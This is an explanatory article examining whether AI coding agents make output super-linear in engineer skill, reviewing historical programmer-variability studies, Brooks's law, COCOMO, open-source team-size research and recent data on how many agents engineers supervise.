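# AI coding tools, the gap between engineers' output, and headcount as a measure of capacity

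## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

AI coding tools are programs that write, edit and test software on an engineer's instructions. They run on large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. GitHub, a website where engineers store and share code, launched the first widely used one, Copilot, in June 2022. Early versions completed the line an engineer was typing, while current ones can take a written task and return finished code some time later.

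The software industry has long talked of the "10x engineer", a rare person who produces ten times as much as an ordinary colleague. Many people in the industry now believe that AI tools multiply the output of the best engineers far more than that of the rest. They conclude that an organisation's headcount (the number of engineers it employs) no longer shows its capacity (the amount of useful software it can deliver in a given time). This does not necessarily follow. If every company employed the same mix of strong and weak engineers, a company with 200 engineers would still deliver roughly ten times as much as a company with 20, however much more the strong ones produced.

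### How proponents put it in 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, raised the idea as a question in late January 2026. In a social media post that drew more than 7 million views, according to the podcast SuperDataScience, he asked what would happen to the ratio between the average engineer and the best one, and thought it quite possible that the ratio would grow a lot. By the end of April he was surer. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, the write-up of a talk to startup founders, put the peak for people who work very well with AI agents far above ten times. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. He had an AI model clean up the transcript, so some of the wording may be the model's.)

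Karpathy also separates two effects. "Vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and let the AI build it, raises the floor because almost anyone can now make software. "Agentic engineering", the professional skill of directing agents without letting quality slip, raises the ceiling. If both rise, the ratio of ceiling to floor could grow or shrink, and his argument requires it to grow.

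The press version of the claim appeared on 28 May, when Forbes' *AI Coding Power Users Are Churning Out 46X More Code* (2026) said the 10x era might be over. It cited a report from the maker of Cursor, an AI code editor, in which the top 1% of AI-active developers wrote 46 times as many AI-generated lines a day as the median active user. Forbes cautioned that lines of code are a very imperfect measure of productivity, since more code can also mean a bigger mess. A more recent version, in Doerrfeld's *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026), counts agents per person. That article, published on 3 December, is about the Kiro team at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

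The consultancy Bain describes the "5 times to 10 times engineer" as quickly becoming reality. In its 2024 survey, business leaders projected that software productivity would rise 20% to 30%, and many now expect it to increase by a factor of five to ten over the next several years.

These statements sound alike but measure different things. Bain's executives compare the same departments before and after AI. If every engineer became ten times as productive, the executives' expectations would be met, but the ratio between the best engineer and the typical one would not change. Karpathy's January question compares the best engineer with the mean, while Forbes compares the top with the median, the person in the middle of the ranking. The choice matters because a few very productive people pull the mean up. Suppose five engineers finish 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20 tasks in a month. The median is 2 and the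 mean is 6, so the best engineer finishes 10 times as many tasks as the median but about 3.3 times as many as the mean.

### From a line of code to a release

Measured output also depends on the stage of production at which one counts it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides production into six successive stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases.

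An online shop wants to let customers save a second delivery address. Someone on the team opens an issue, an entry in the task list that describes the change, and an engineer takes it on. She creates a branch, a separate version of the code where she can work without disturbing anyone else, and writes new lines in several files. She saves each group of related changes as a commit, with a short description, so that she or a colleague can reverse it later. When the feature works, she opens a pull request, which tells colleagues that the changes are ready for review. They read the code, perhaps ask for alterations, and then merge it into the main branch, the version the whole team shares. All of this is kept in a repository, the store for one project. Some days later the team packages the repository as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and customers can save a second address.

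Each stage combines many units from the stage before, and this takes effort because engineers must decide what belongs together, check that it works and settle disagreements about design. An engineer who writes twice as many lines may therefore open fewer than twice as many pull requests, and the team may publish hardly any more releases. Pass-through is the share of a percentage gain at one stage that carries over to the next. If lines of code rise by 100% and pull requests by 40%, pass-through between those two stages is 40%. Capacity should be measured at the last stage, where software reaches users, but counts of AI-generated lines, including the one behind the Forbes headline, measure output at the first.

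### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete, Copilot's original form, suggests the next few words or lines as the engineer types. She accepts or ignores each suggestion. The tool makes the writing faster, but she still decides what to write and in what order.

Sync agents began to spread in early 2025. The engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs tests and corrects its own errors while she watches. She approves the changes and remains responsible for adding them to the shared code. Some agents, like Cursor's, work inside a code editor. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take instructions through a command line or a separate window.

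Async agents complete an assigned task unattended. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025, and an engineer gives it work by assigning it an issue, as she would a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote machine, makes the edits, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the engineer, who can merge the result, ask for changes or discard it. The distinction between sync and async is now less clear, since Claude Code and Codex can work in either mode. Demirer and colleagues note that in practice the two differ in the size of the task and how closely the engineer supervises.

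In the scheme that Demirer and colleagues drew up in May 2026, each generation of AI coding tools handles more of the production chain. Autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines of code. Sync agents produce lines and files, and help people with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising changes. Async agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. In all three generations, people start projects, publish releases and do most of the reviewing.

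Agents also turn AI use into a cost that managers can see. Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. AI companies bill by the token and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, an agent that reads 400,000 tokens of existing code and writes 8,000 tokens of new code costs $2.00 for the reading and $0.20 for the writing. Tools reduce the bill by caching, which means storing text the model has already read so that rereading it costs less. An engineer using autocomplete could use only as many tokens as her own typing called for, but with async agents she can start several tasks at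 once and leave them running, so two engineers on the same salary may run up very different bills.

### What "super-linear" means

Output is super-linear in some input when it rises more than in proportion to that input. A common way to write the relation is

output = A × x^b

where x is the amount of the input, A sets the general level, and the exponent b, the output elasticity, sets how output responds when x changes. A 1% rise in x brings a rise of roughly b% in output. Output is super-linear when b is above 1, proportional when b equals 1, and sub-linear when b is below 1. With A set at 10, the three cases look like this:

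| Input (x) | Output if b = 0.5 | Output if b = 1 | Output if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 16 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

Quadrupling the input doubles output when b is 0.5, quadruples it when b is 1, and multiplies it by eight when b is 1.5. Output rises with input in all three columns, but the return on each further unit falls when b is 0.5, stays the same when b is 1, and rises when b is 1.5.

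A and b are easy to confuse in conversation because "AI multiplies output" could describe a change in either. A tool that doubles A doubles everyone's output and leaves the ratios between people unchanged. Only a change in b alters those ratios.

People who call output super-linear rarely say which input they mean. The input x could be the engineer's skill, the money spent on AI, or the number of engineers, and a high b for one of them is no evidence about b for the others.

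Most people who say that AI magnifies the 10x engineer are talking about **skill**. Skill has no natural unit, so a practical substitute is each engineer's output before using AI tools. Suppose two invented engineers, Ines and Paul, used to finish 16 and 4 tasks a month. If both start using AI and their output follows the formula with A = 10 and b = 0.5, Ines finishes 40 tasks a month (10 times the square root of 16) and Paul finishes 20 (10 times the square root of 4).

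The relative gap, the ratio of Ines's output to Paul's, has shrunk from 4 to 2, while the absolute gap, the difference between their outputs, has grown from 12 tasks to 20. It is therefore true both that AI narrows the gap between engineers and that it widens it, depending on the measure. A manager with one AI licence would get more output by giving it to Ines, who gains 24 tasks, than to Paul, who gains 16, even though his output grows by a factor of 5 and hers by a factor of 2.5.

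When one engineer's output is divided by another's, A cancels out, so the new ratio equals the old ratio to the power b. The relative gap therefore widens exactly when output is super-linear in skill. With b = 1.5, for example, the fourfold gap between Ines and Paul would become eightfold. The absolute gap can't be used to test for super-linearity, because a large enough A will widen it at almost any b.

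The rule's weakness is that it assumes AI rewards the same ability that made Ines productive before. Karpathy's agentic engineer needs to write precise specifications, judge code written by other people and machines, and keep several jobs going. Someone with a middling record at writing code by hand may be excellent at this. In that case the old ranking would predict little and the estimated b would be low, but the gap between the best and the median engineer working with AI could still be enormous.

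**AI spending.** Here x is the number of tokens an engineer uses, or their cost in dollars. b depends on spending as well as output, so output figures alone cannot settle the question. Suppose an engineer produces eight times as much as an equally skilled colleague. The comparison gives a b of 1.5 if she spent four times as much on tokens, 1 if she spent eight times as much, and only 0.5 if she spent 64 times as much. If stronger engineers also choose to spend more, comparing engineers of different skill would attribute some of the effect of skill to tokens. Giving randomly chosen engineers a larger token budget would be a cleaner test.

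The best way to divide an AI budget depends on the value of b for spending. Suppose a team can buy 16 units of tokens and output follows the table above. With b = 0.5, four engineers with 4 units each produce 80 in total, and one engineer with all 16 produces 40. With b = 1.5, the four produce 320 and the one produces 640. Giving most of the tokens to a few people makes sense only if output is super-linear in spending or if those people are much better at using them.

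**Number of engineers.** If b equals 1, doubling the staff doubles capacity, and headcount is a good measure of it. If b is below 1, each added engineer contributes less than the one before, for example because people spend more time coordinating. If b is above 1, large organisations get more out of each engineer than small ones, which is an argument for hiring. Someone who says a team of five can now match a department of fifty is therefore making a claim about skill or AI spending, because a b above 1 would put the department further ahead.

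### Why managers count people

Managers use headcount as a proxy for capacity because they set budgets, hiring plans and schedules in people. Pay has been the largest cost of making software. Tido Carriero, Cursor's vice president of engineering, described the old process to Forbes as a conveyor belt in which a product manager drafted a specification, a senior engineer turned it into a design, and mid-level engineers wrote the code by hand. He said that writing the code took roughly 80% of the research and development budget. Finance departments therefore control spending by approving posts. Planners also use headcount to meet deadlines. If a project needs 36 person-months of work and is due in four months, a planner with six engineers asks for three more.

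The planner assumes that b equals 1 for the number of engineers and that A stays constant. *Engineering management after the cost of code collapsed* (Jedda, 2026), written by a director of engineering, likewise says that headcount planning depends on output scaling with people. Jedda does not conclude that the practice is obsolete, and he calls the idea of running the same plans with half the staff "a bet, not a fact".

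Headcount is also attractive because anyone can look it up. Output is much harder to measure because counting lines of code favors longer code, pull requests range from a corrected typo to a rewritten payment system, and the value of a release may take a year to show.

Headcount can be a useful proxy for capacity even though it is rough, and it works better for larger groups. Most differences between individuals average out in a department of 500 engineers, so two such departments may deliver similar amounts even if their best engineers are far ahead of their worst. In a startup of six, one exceptional hire can double what the company builds. Differences in AI spending do not average out in the same way, because spending is usually a company-wide choice. Two departments of 500 with identical staff could differ twentyfold in what they spend on tokens and still have the same headcount.

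## How much engineers and teams differed before AI tools

Headcount would measure capacity exactly if every engineer produced the same amount and each new hire added as much as the last. Researchers studied both conditions for decades before AI tools arrived. They found that engineers' output differed a good deal, though by less than the popular idea of the 10x programmer suggests, and that large teams usually produced somewhat less per person than small ones.

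### The 28-to-1 ratio

The most famous number in this field came from an experiment comparing two ways of using a computer. In the mid-1960s most programmers handed their programs to a computer centre and waited for the results. Newer time-sharing systems let many people work at terminals connected to one computer, but they cost more, and managers wanted to know whether they were worth it. In January 1968, Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* described a test with twelve programmers who had an average of seven years' experience.

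Each of the twelve programmers wrote and debugged two programs. One, called Algebra, computed the value of equations typed in at a terminal, and the other, Maze, found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. They each debugged one program on the time-sharing system and the other under simulated office conditions, with a two-hour wait for each run. Debugging time was measured from when a program compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

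Time-sharing was faster, with a mean of 34.5 hours against 50.2 on Algebra and 4.0 against 12.3 on Maze. But the researchers thought the differences between people mattered more. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest needed 6, which gives the ratio of 28 to 1. The ratio was 26 to 1 for debugging Maze, and 16 to 1 and 25 to 1 for writing Algebra and Maze. Sackman and colleagues were most impressed by the slow end of the range, and wrote about the savings a company could make by detecting poor performers but said little about finding brilliant ones.

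Lampson (1967), a computer scientist, complained that an earlier version of the paper failed to consider what its numbers meant, but the ratio spread anyway. According to Dickey's 1981 letter *Programmer Variability*, the 1968 article printed only the extremes and not the individual results, a panellist quoted those extremes at a NATO conference that October, and the trade press copied them from there.

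Dickey went back to the individual results and identified the two programmers. The one who took 170 hours had worked in machine language, the computer's own low-level instructions, and had waited two hours for each run. The one who took 6 hours had used a high-level language on the time-sharing system. The ratio of 170 to 6 therefore reflects differences in language and ways of working as well as differences between the two people. After allowing for those differences, Dickey could attribute a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

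Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a similar correction and arrived at a higher figure. When he compared only people who had worked under the same conditions, the largest ratio fell to 14 to 1, and when he also left out the three machine-language programmers it fell to 9.5 to 1. (His text assigns the 28 to Maze, but his own table and the 1968 article both give it for Algebra.)

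He also objected to comparing the slowest person with the fastest, because the ratio of their times rises with the number of people tested. Suppose working times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the typical person in the slower half takes twice as long as the typical person in the faster half. The slowest person will then take about 5 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, about 13 times in a group of 100, and about 23 times in a group of 500.

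Prechelt proposed dividing the median time of the slower half of a group by the median time of the faster half, or doing the same with the slowest and fastest quarters. He then applied both measures to working times he had collected from other software experiments, which included 1,491 measurements of 614 people on 61 tasks.

| Comparison | Debugging Algebra, 1968 | Typical in Prechelt's collection |
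|---|---|---|
| Slowest person to fastest, conditions mixed | 28 | not computed |
| Slowest person to fastest, same conditions | 14.2 | rarely above 10, except when writing programs |
| Slowest quarter to fastest quarter | 5.8 | 2 to 3 |
| Slower half to faster half | 3.3 | about 2 |

Most of the people in Prechelt's collection were students, whose training is more uniform than that of working programmers, so he warned that the spread among professionals might be somewhat larger. A 1984 field study gives some evidence that it is not much larger. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister gave one task to 166 professionals from 35 organisations, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

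### What is left of the 10x programmer

In *What Does 10x Mean*, Steve McConnell, a well-known writer on software practice, defends the tenfold difference between programmers as one of the most replicated results in software engineering. He says it holds among programmers with the same level of experience and applies to whole teams as well as individuals.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides making different comparisons. A tenfold gap between the best and worst person in a sizeable group is unremarkable, as the bell-curve example shows. But Karpathy and Forbes compare the best engineers with the average or median one, and the older evidence suggests that this gap is smaller. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives a ratio of 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average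 ones, not ten.

Working times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, and Prechelt found that they have a long tail on the slow side. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nexus Decode, 2020) reports that an analyst at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute also traced most of the differences to a few very low performances. If the tail consists mainly of people who got stuck, an employer gains more by helping them, or by not hiring them, than by searching for exceptional engineers.

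These experiments leave out much of what makes an engineer valuable. Everyone solved the same small problem, so nobody could save a month by seeing that a feature was unnecessary, or delay colleagues by a month with a bad design. Some of Prechelt's subjects also finished sooner by handing in worse work. The experiments support a two- to fourfold gap in speed between strong and ordinary engineers, but they provide very little evidence about the gap in judgement.

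### Brooks's law and the cost of a bigger team

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, attacked the practice of counting people in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His best-known conclusion is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, which takes time from the colleagues who know the project. They also add to the number of pairs of people who have to keep each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 such pairs:

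| People in the team | Pairs | Colleagues each person must keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |

Between the first row and the last, the team grows 10 times and the number of pairs more than 120 times. If each pair talks for 15 minutes a week and everyone works 40 hours, each person in the team of five spends an hour a week talking, and the team has 195 hours left for other work. In the team of fifty, each person spends more than 12 hours talking, and the team has about 1,390 hours left, roughly 7 times as many. On these assumptions, once a team has more than about 80 people, each further hire would reduce the hours left for other work.

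Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. Ten teams of five, whose leaders also talk to one another, need only 145 pairs instead of 1,225. The drawback is that two engineers in different teams may make conflicting changes without knowing it.

The time spent training newcomers explains why lateness matters in Brooks's law. The earlier planner has six engineers for 36 person-months of work due in four months, and asks for three more. Without them, the team would finish two months late. In this example, each newcomer produces nothing in the first month and takes up half of one colleague's time. If the three join at the start, the team delivers 4.5 person-months in the first month and 9 in each month after that, and finishes about two weeks late. If they join with a month to go, the team delivers 4.5 person-months in that month instead of 6, and is further behind at the deadline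 than it would have been without them.

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, turned the cost of size into a formula that planners could use. He published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981, and its basic version is

effort = a × size^b

with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. Boehm estimated a and b from completed projects. For small teams working on familiar kinds of software he set a at 2.4 and b at 1.05. For software that has to run under tight constraints, such as a control system built into a machine, he set them at 3.6 and 1.20.

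With the second pair of values, a 10,000-line program takes 3.6 × 10^1.2, or about 57, person-months, and a 100,000-line program takes 3.6 × 100^1.2, or about 904. The larger program has ten times the code but takes nearly 16 times the labour, so each person-month yields about 111 lines instead of 175.

In COCOMO, the exponent b applies to program size, so a value above 1 means that effort grows faster than size and output grows more slowly than labour. Solving the formula for size gives an output elasticity of labour of 1/b, which is 0.95 for familiar software and 0.83 for constrained software. Doubling the person-months then produces 1.94 or 1.78 times as much code.

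Other industrial data are less clear. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) summarises an analysis by Lavazza and colleagues of a large international collection of company projects, which measured output by the functions delivered to users. In most cases they could not tell with confidence whether larger projects were more or less efficient. Larger projects were more efficient in Java and Visual Basic, but less efficient in PL/I, an older language. COCOMO's exponents are best treated as a reasonable planning assumption, since the penalty for size varies a lot between kinds of project.

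### Why two studies of open-source teams reached opposite results

Open-source projects usually accept contributions from anyone, and their full commit history is public, so researchers can see who contributed what in any given week. Two groups at ETH Zurich used these histories to measure how output changes with team size.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They compared the number of people active in each five-day window with the output in that window. On average, output grew in proportion to the number of active people raised to a power of about 4/3, so doubling that number multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5.

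They offered two explanations. One is that contributions prompt further contributions, as when one developer's change reveals an error that another then fixes. The other is that a larger group is more likely to include somebody extraordinarily prolific, which would raise output even without cooperation. If the share of contributors who make more than r commits is proportional to 1/r^μ, the largest expected contribution among c people is about c^(1/μ). When μ is below 1, the top few people account for so much of the total that it also grows as about c^(1/μ). With μ at 0.75, output rises as c^(4/3).

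For Apache, the second explanation accounts for only part of the effect that Sornette and colleagues measured. They estimated μ at 0.92, which predicts an exponent of about 1.09, but the exponent they measured was 1.5. Something else must have contributed, either real cooperation or a flaw in the measurement. The most prolific contributors may also have been volunteers with more free time, which would make them poor evidence about employees who all work the same hours.

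In 2016 Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer reported the reverse. They studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers each and measured output by commits and by edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn the old version of a file into the new one. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as part of the team. Output per team member fell as teams grew, with an exponent of −0.86 for edit distance and −0.75 for commits. Total output therefore grew with exponents of 0.14 and 0.25, so doubling the team raised it by only 10% in edit distance and 19% in commits.

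Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the other group had chosen only large projects. (Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer, observed that people each contribute less as their group grows.) In their own 2014 study, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers. They accepted that their result holds only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite may be true of larger projects.

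The definition of a team also differed, and an invented project shows how much that can matter. In a quiet week four people make 12 commits, and in the week before a release eight people make 32. If the team is everyone who committed in the past five days, it has doubled in size and produced 2.7 times as much, although the approaching release may have made everyone busier. Over three years, the number of people who committed in the past 295 days rises from 10 to 40, mainly because the project attracts occasional contributors, while weekly output stays between 12 and 32 commits. Output in the same project therefore grows faster than team size under the five-day definition and barely changes with team size under the 295-day definition.

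Gut and Goldman tested these explanations in 2024 by collecting the data again and running each method on both sets of projects. They also found a flaw in each method, corrected both flaws, and repeated the runs. The table shows how many projects had output that came out super-linear.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2016 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
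| The same, without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method mattered more than the choice of projects. The 2014 analysis was flawed because it used a filter that the original article had not made plain. Sornette and colleagues estimated an exponent for each 250-day period and averaged the results, but they seem to have kept only the periods whose exponent differed from zero with high statistical confidence. An exponent near zero means that extra people added almost nothing, so the filter raised the average by removing low values. Without it, the average exponent fell by about 15%. Gut and Goldman also learned from one of the 2014 researchers that the group had counted edited files rather than commits.

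The problem with the 2016 study came from the first months of each project. Developers often write a program privately and upload it to GitHub when they make it public. The upload looks like a huge burst of work by one or two people, so tiny teams appear much more productive than they were and later, larger teams look worse by comparison. The share of super-linear projects differed by 99 percentage points between the original studies, and still differed by 49 after Gut and Goldman corrected both methods and applied them to all the projects. They did not test whether the difference between the 5-day and 295-day windows explains the remaining gap.

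Later researchers who separated projects by size found a pattern that fits parts of both studies. As Gut and Goldman recount, Gote and colleagues refined the 2016 analysis and found slight gains from size in teams of fewer than 20 people and losses in larger ones. Murić and colleagues, who looked only at projects with fewer than 20 contributors, found that output grew faster than the number of contributors, though this effect began to weaken above ten.

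Murić and colleagues also measured how evenly a team shared its work, using an "effective team size" that equals the actual size when everyone does the same amount. If one member of a team of five does 80% of the work and the others do 5% each, the effective size is about 2.2. Teams were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended much the same arrangement, which he compared to a surgeon supported by a team.

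### How far headcount misled

COCOMO is a better guide for companies than the open-source exponents, because employees work regular hours while volunteers come and go. Its two elasticities imply that a department with ten times as many engineers as another delivers 7 to 9 times as much in the same period. A manager who assumed it would deliver ten times as much would have overestimated its output by 12% to 47%.

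Differences between individuals made headcount a less accurate measure of capacity for small teams than for large ones. Prechelt found that the standard deviation of working times was about half the mean. If output varies as much as working time and a company hires at random, the output of a team of n people typically differs from its expected value by 50% divided by the square root of n. That is about 20% for a team of six, 5% for a department of 100 and 2% for one of 500. In about three of every ten pairs of six-person teams, one team would produce at least a third more than the other.

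Companies do not hire at random. If strong engineers gather at a few employers, their advantage does not average out, no matter how many of them there are, and McConnell's tenfold differences between teams would be possible. Even with random hiring, a team of six would outproduce a team of eight about one time in seven.

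## How one engineer directs several AI agents, and what limits the number

In the older experiments, strong engineers were two to four times as fast as ordinary ones, and everyone worked on one task at a time. With async agents, an engineer can have several tasks under way at once. How much more she produces depends on how long the agents run without her and how much of her attention each one needs.

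### A model of divided attention

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent works on a task unattended for *T* minutes. The engineer then spends *a* minutes checking the result and writing instructions for the next task. Each cycle takes *T* + *a* minutes, so she can keep (*T* + *a*)/*a* agents busy. Since every task takes *a* minutes of her time, she finishes 60/*a* tasks an hour.

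With T = 40 and a = 10, she keeps 5 agents busy and finishes 6 tasks an hour. With a single agent, she would finish one task every 50 minutes, or 1.2 an hour. A sixth agent would not increase her output, because it would only wait for her.

| Case | T (minutes) | a (minutes) | Agents kept busy | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Agents run for longer | 90 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
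| Each task needs half the attention | 40 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Switching between tasks costs her 5 minutes | 40 | 15 | 3.7 | 4 |

A longer T lets an engineer direct more agents, but she still finishes the same number of tasks per hour, so her output rises only if the tasks are also larger. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of what an engineer produces. At ten minutes of attention per task, the 50 agents in the headline about Amazon's Kiro team would each have to run alone for more than eight hours, and the engineer would still finish six tasks an hour.

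Agents also finish at irregular intervals. If running times and attention times vary randomly around their averages, several agents sometimes wait for her at once, and at other times she waits for them. Assuming exponential distributions, a standard choice in queueing theory, five agents keep her busy about 80% of the time, and she finishes 4.8 tasks an hour instead of 6. With eight agents, she finishes 5.8.

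### How a small advantage can multiply

Tasks differ in size, and agents fail at some of them. A fuller measure of output per hour is

success rate × task size × 60/a

where task size is the number of hours an engineer would need to do the task by hand. Ines and Paul, the two invented engineers, might compare like this:

| | Paul | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 75% |
| Task size | 2 hours | 3 hours |
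| Attention per task | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tasks per hour | 4 | 6 |
| Output per hour, in hours of hand work | 4 | 13.5 |

Ines is 1.5 times as good as Paul on each of the three factors, so she produces about 3.4 times as much (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If she was also 1.5 times as productive as Paul when both wrote code by hand, output is super-linear in skill, with an exponent b of 3. This is the best argument that AI magnifies the 10x engineer's advantage.

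A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if Paul's is 80%, Ines's can be at most 1.25 times as high. Improving one of the three factors can also worsen another, because agents fail more often on larger tasks and engineers who spend less time checking miss more errors. Ines gets the full 3.4 only if she delegates larger tasks than Paul, checks them faster and still succeeds more often.

AI can also narrow the gap between engineers by supplying skill that the user lacks. Suppose a better agent asks about vague instructions, writes its own tests and corrects its own mistakes. Paul's success rate rises to 80% and Ines's to 85%, and both can now delegate three-hour tasks. Paul's output rises from 4 to 9.6, and Ines's from 13.5 to 15.3. She now produces 1.6 times as much as he does, down from 3.4 times.

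Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, provides evidence for both mechanisms. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task. Each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while each prompt from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code, in 15% of sessions. Users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. Experts therefore got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, which fits the compounding in the model.

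But most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate, so this factor does little to distinguish competent engineers from excellent ones. Occupation mattered even less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate of each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of software engineers' rate. The agent seems to supply much of the coding skill but less of the understanding of the problem. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can do well without having written one before. A senior engineer using an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner at that task.

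The AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, which weakens the ratings. One sign of expertise it used was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

### Chains of steps and sudden gains

An engineer can also save attention by checking less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, using each result in the next step, with a person checking only the final result. The paper calls such a run a chain.

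One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps as a chain, leaving the data scientist to check only the report. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but does not add to the checking. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because putting a person in the middle would split the chain and create a second result to check.

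A hypothetical example shows why this can produce sudden gains. A task has three steps, and each takes an engineer 12 minutes by hand. If she uses AI, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, whether the AI does one step or all three. If an attempt fails, she starts it again. The table shows her average time on the whole task, in minutes.

| Chance that AI gets a step right | All by hand | AI, checked after every step | AI, checked once at the end |
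|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 60 | 80 |
| 65% | 36 | 46 | 36 |
| 80% | 36 | 38 | 20 |
| 95% | 36 | 32 | 12 |

Improving the AI from 50% to 65% saves her no time, because working by hand is still at least as quick. Improving it from 65% to 80% cuts her time by almost half. At about 65% she also switches from doing all three steps to doing none of them. Demirer and colleagues explain sudden gains in the same way. They argue that AI improves smoothly, but a firm has a limited number of ways to organise the work and switches when another becomes cheaper. In the example, the saving starts from zero at about 65% and then grows quickly, so someone who looked only at 60% and 80% would see a jump.

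Thresholds could widen the gap between engineers. If Ines writes instructions clear enough for each step to succeed 80% of the time and Paul manages only 65%, she finishes in 20 minutes while he gains nothing from the same tool. Thresholds could also narrow the gap. Demirer and colleagues point out that a firm might replace several specialists with one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees the chain. Which happens depends largely on whether checking the final result takes as much skill as doing the steps.

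The paper tests the theory by linking descriptions of the tasks in American occupations to data on which tasks people do with Anthropic's models. An AI model put each occupation's tasks in order, and the tasks that people gave to AI tended to be next to one another. People used AI for fewer of the tasks that suit it when those tasks were scattered through a job. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, people gave them to AI more often where they also gave it the neighbouring tasks. These results support the idea of chains but do not measure output, so the sudden gains are still a prediction. The assumption that checking takes a fixed amount of time is also doubtful for software, where a larger change usually takes longer to review unless automated tests do most of the checking.

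### How many agents engineers run

Most engineers ran far fewer than five agents at once in the spring of 2026. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, counted how many Claude Code sessions each user had active at once over 30 days. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of active users peaked at one or two agents, 11.4% at three, and 4.7% at four or more. Even people who sometimes ran four or more spent about 80% of their active time with a single agent. Across all companies, only 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent. The count excludes other tools and any sub-agents that an agent starts by itself to handle parts of a task.

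Short runs may explain much of the limit that Jellyfish attributes to human attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. If an engineer needs one minute to read the answer and reply, the model gives (0.75 + 1)/1, or 1.75 agents. She has no use for a third agent, however good she is at following several tasks at once. In early January 2026, only about one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, so the 40-minute runs in the model were still very rare.

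People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose above 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every action to stepping in when something went wrong, which takes less attention per task if they notice the problems in time.

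Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* sorted agent runs by length and by how much of the time a person was involved. Among the longest runs, those with little supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code each (lines added minus lines deleted), while those with heavy supervision added about 1,000. Jellyfish's elevenfold figure comes from this comparison. In shorter runs, supervision made almost no difference.

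Jellyfish Research suggests that people may step in because a run is already going badly, or because the task is delicate and needs little code, and that an unsupervised agent may write many lines while drifting away from its goal. The comparison therefore does not show that leaving an agent alone makes it eleven times as productive. The longest 0.1% of runs led to about 11 times as many merged pull requests per run as the shortest 90%, but they also lasted more than 11 times as long, so agents were no more productive per minute in long runs. Long runs may still save the engineer time, since 83% of the longest runs needed little of it.

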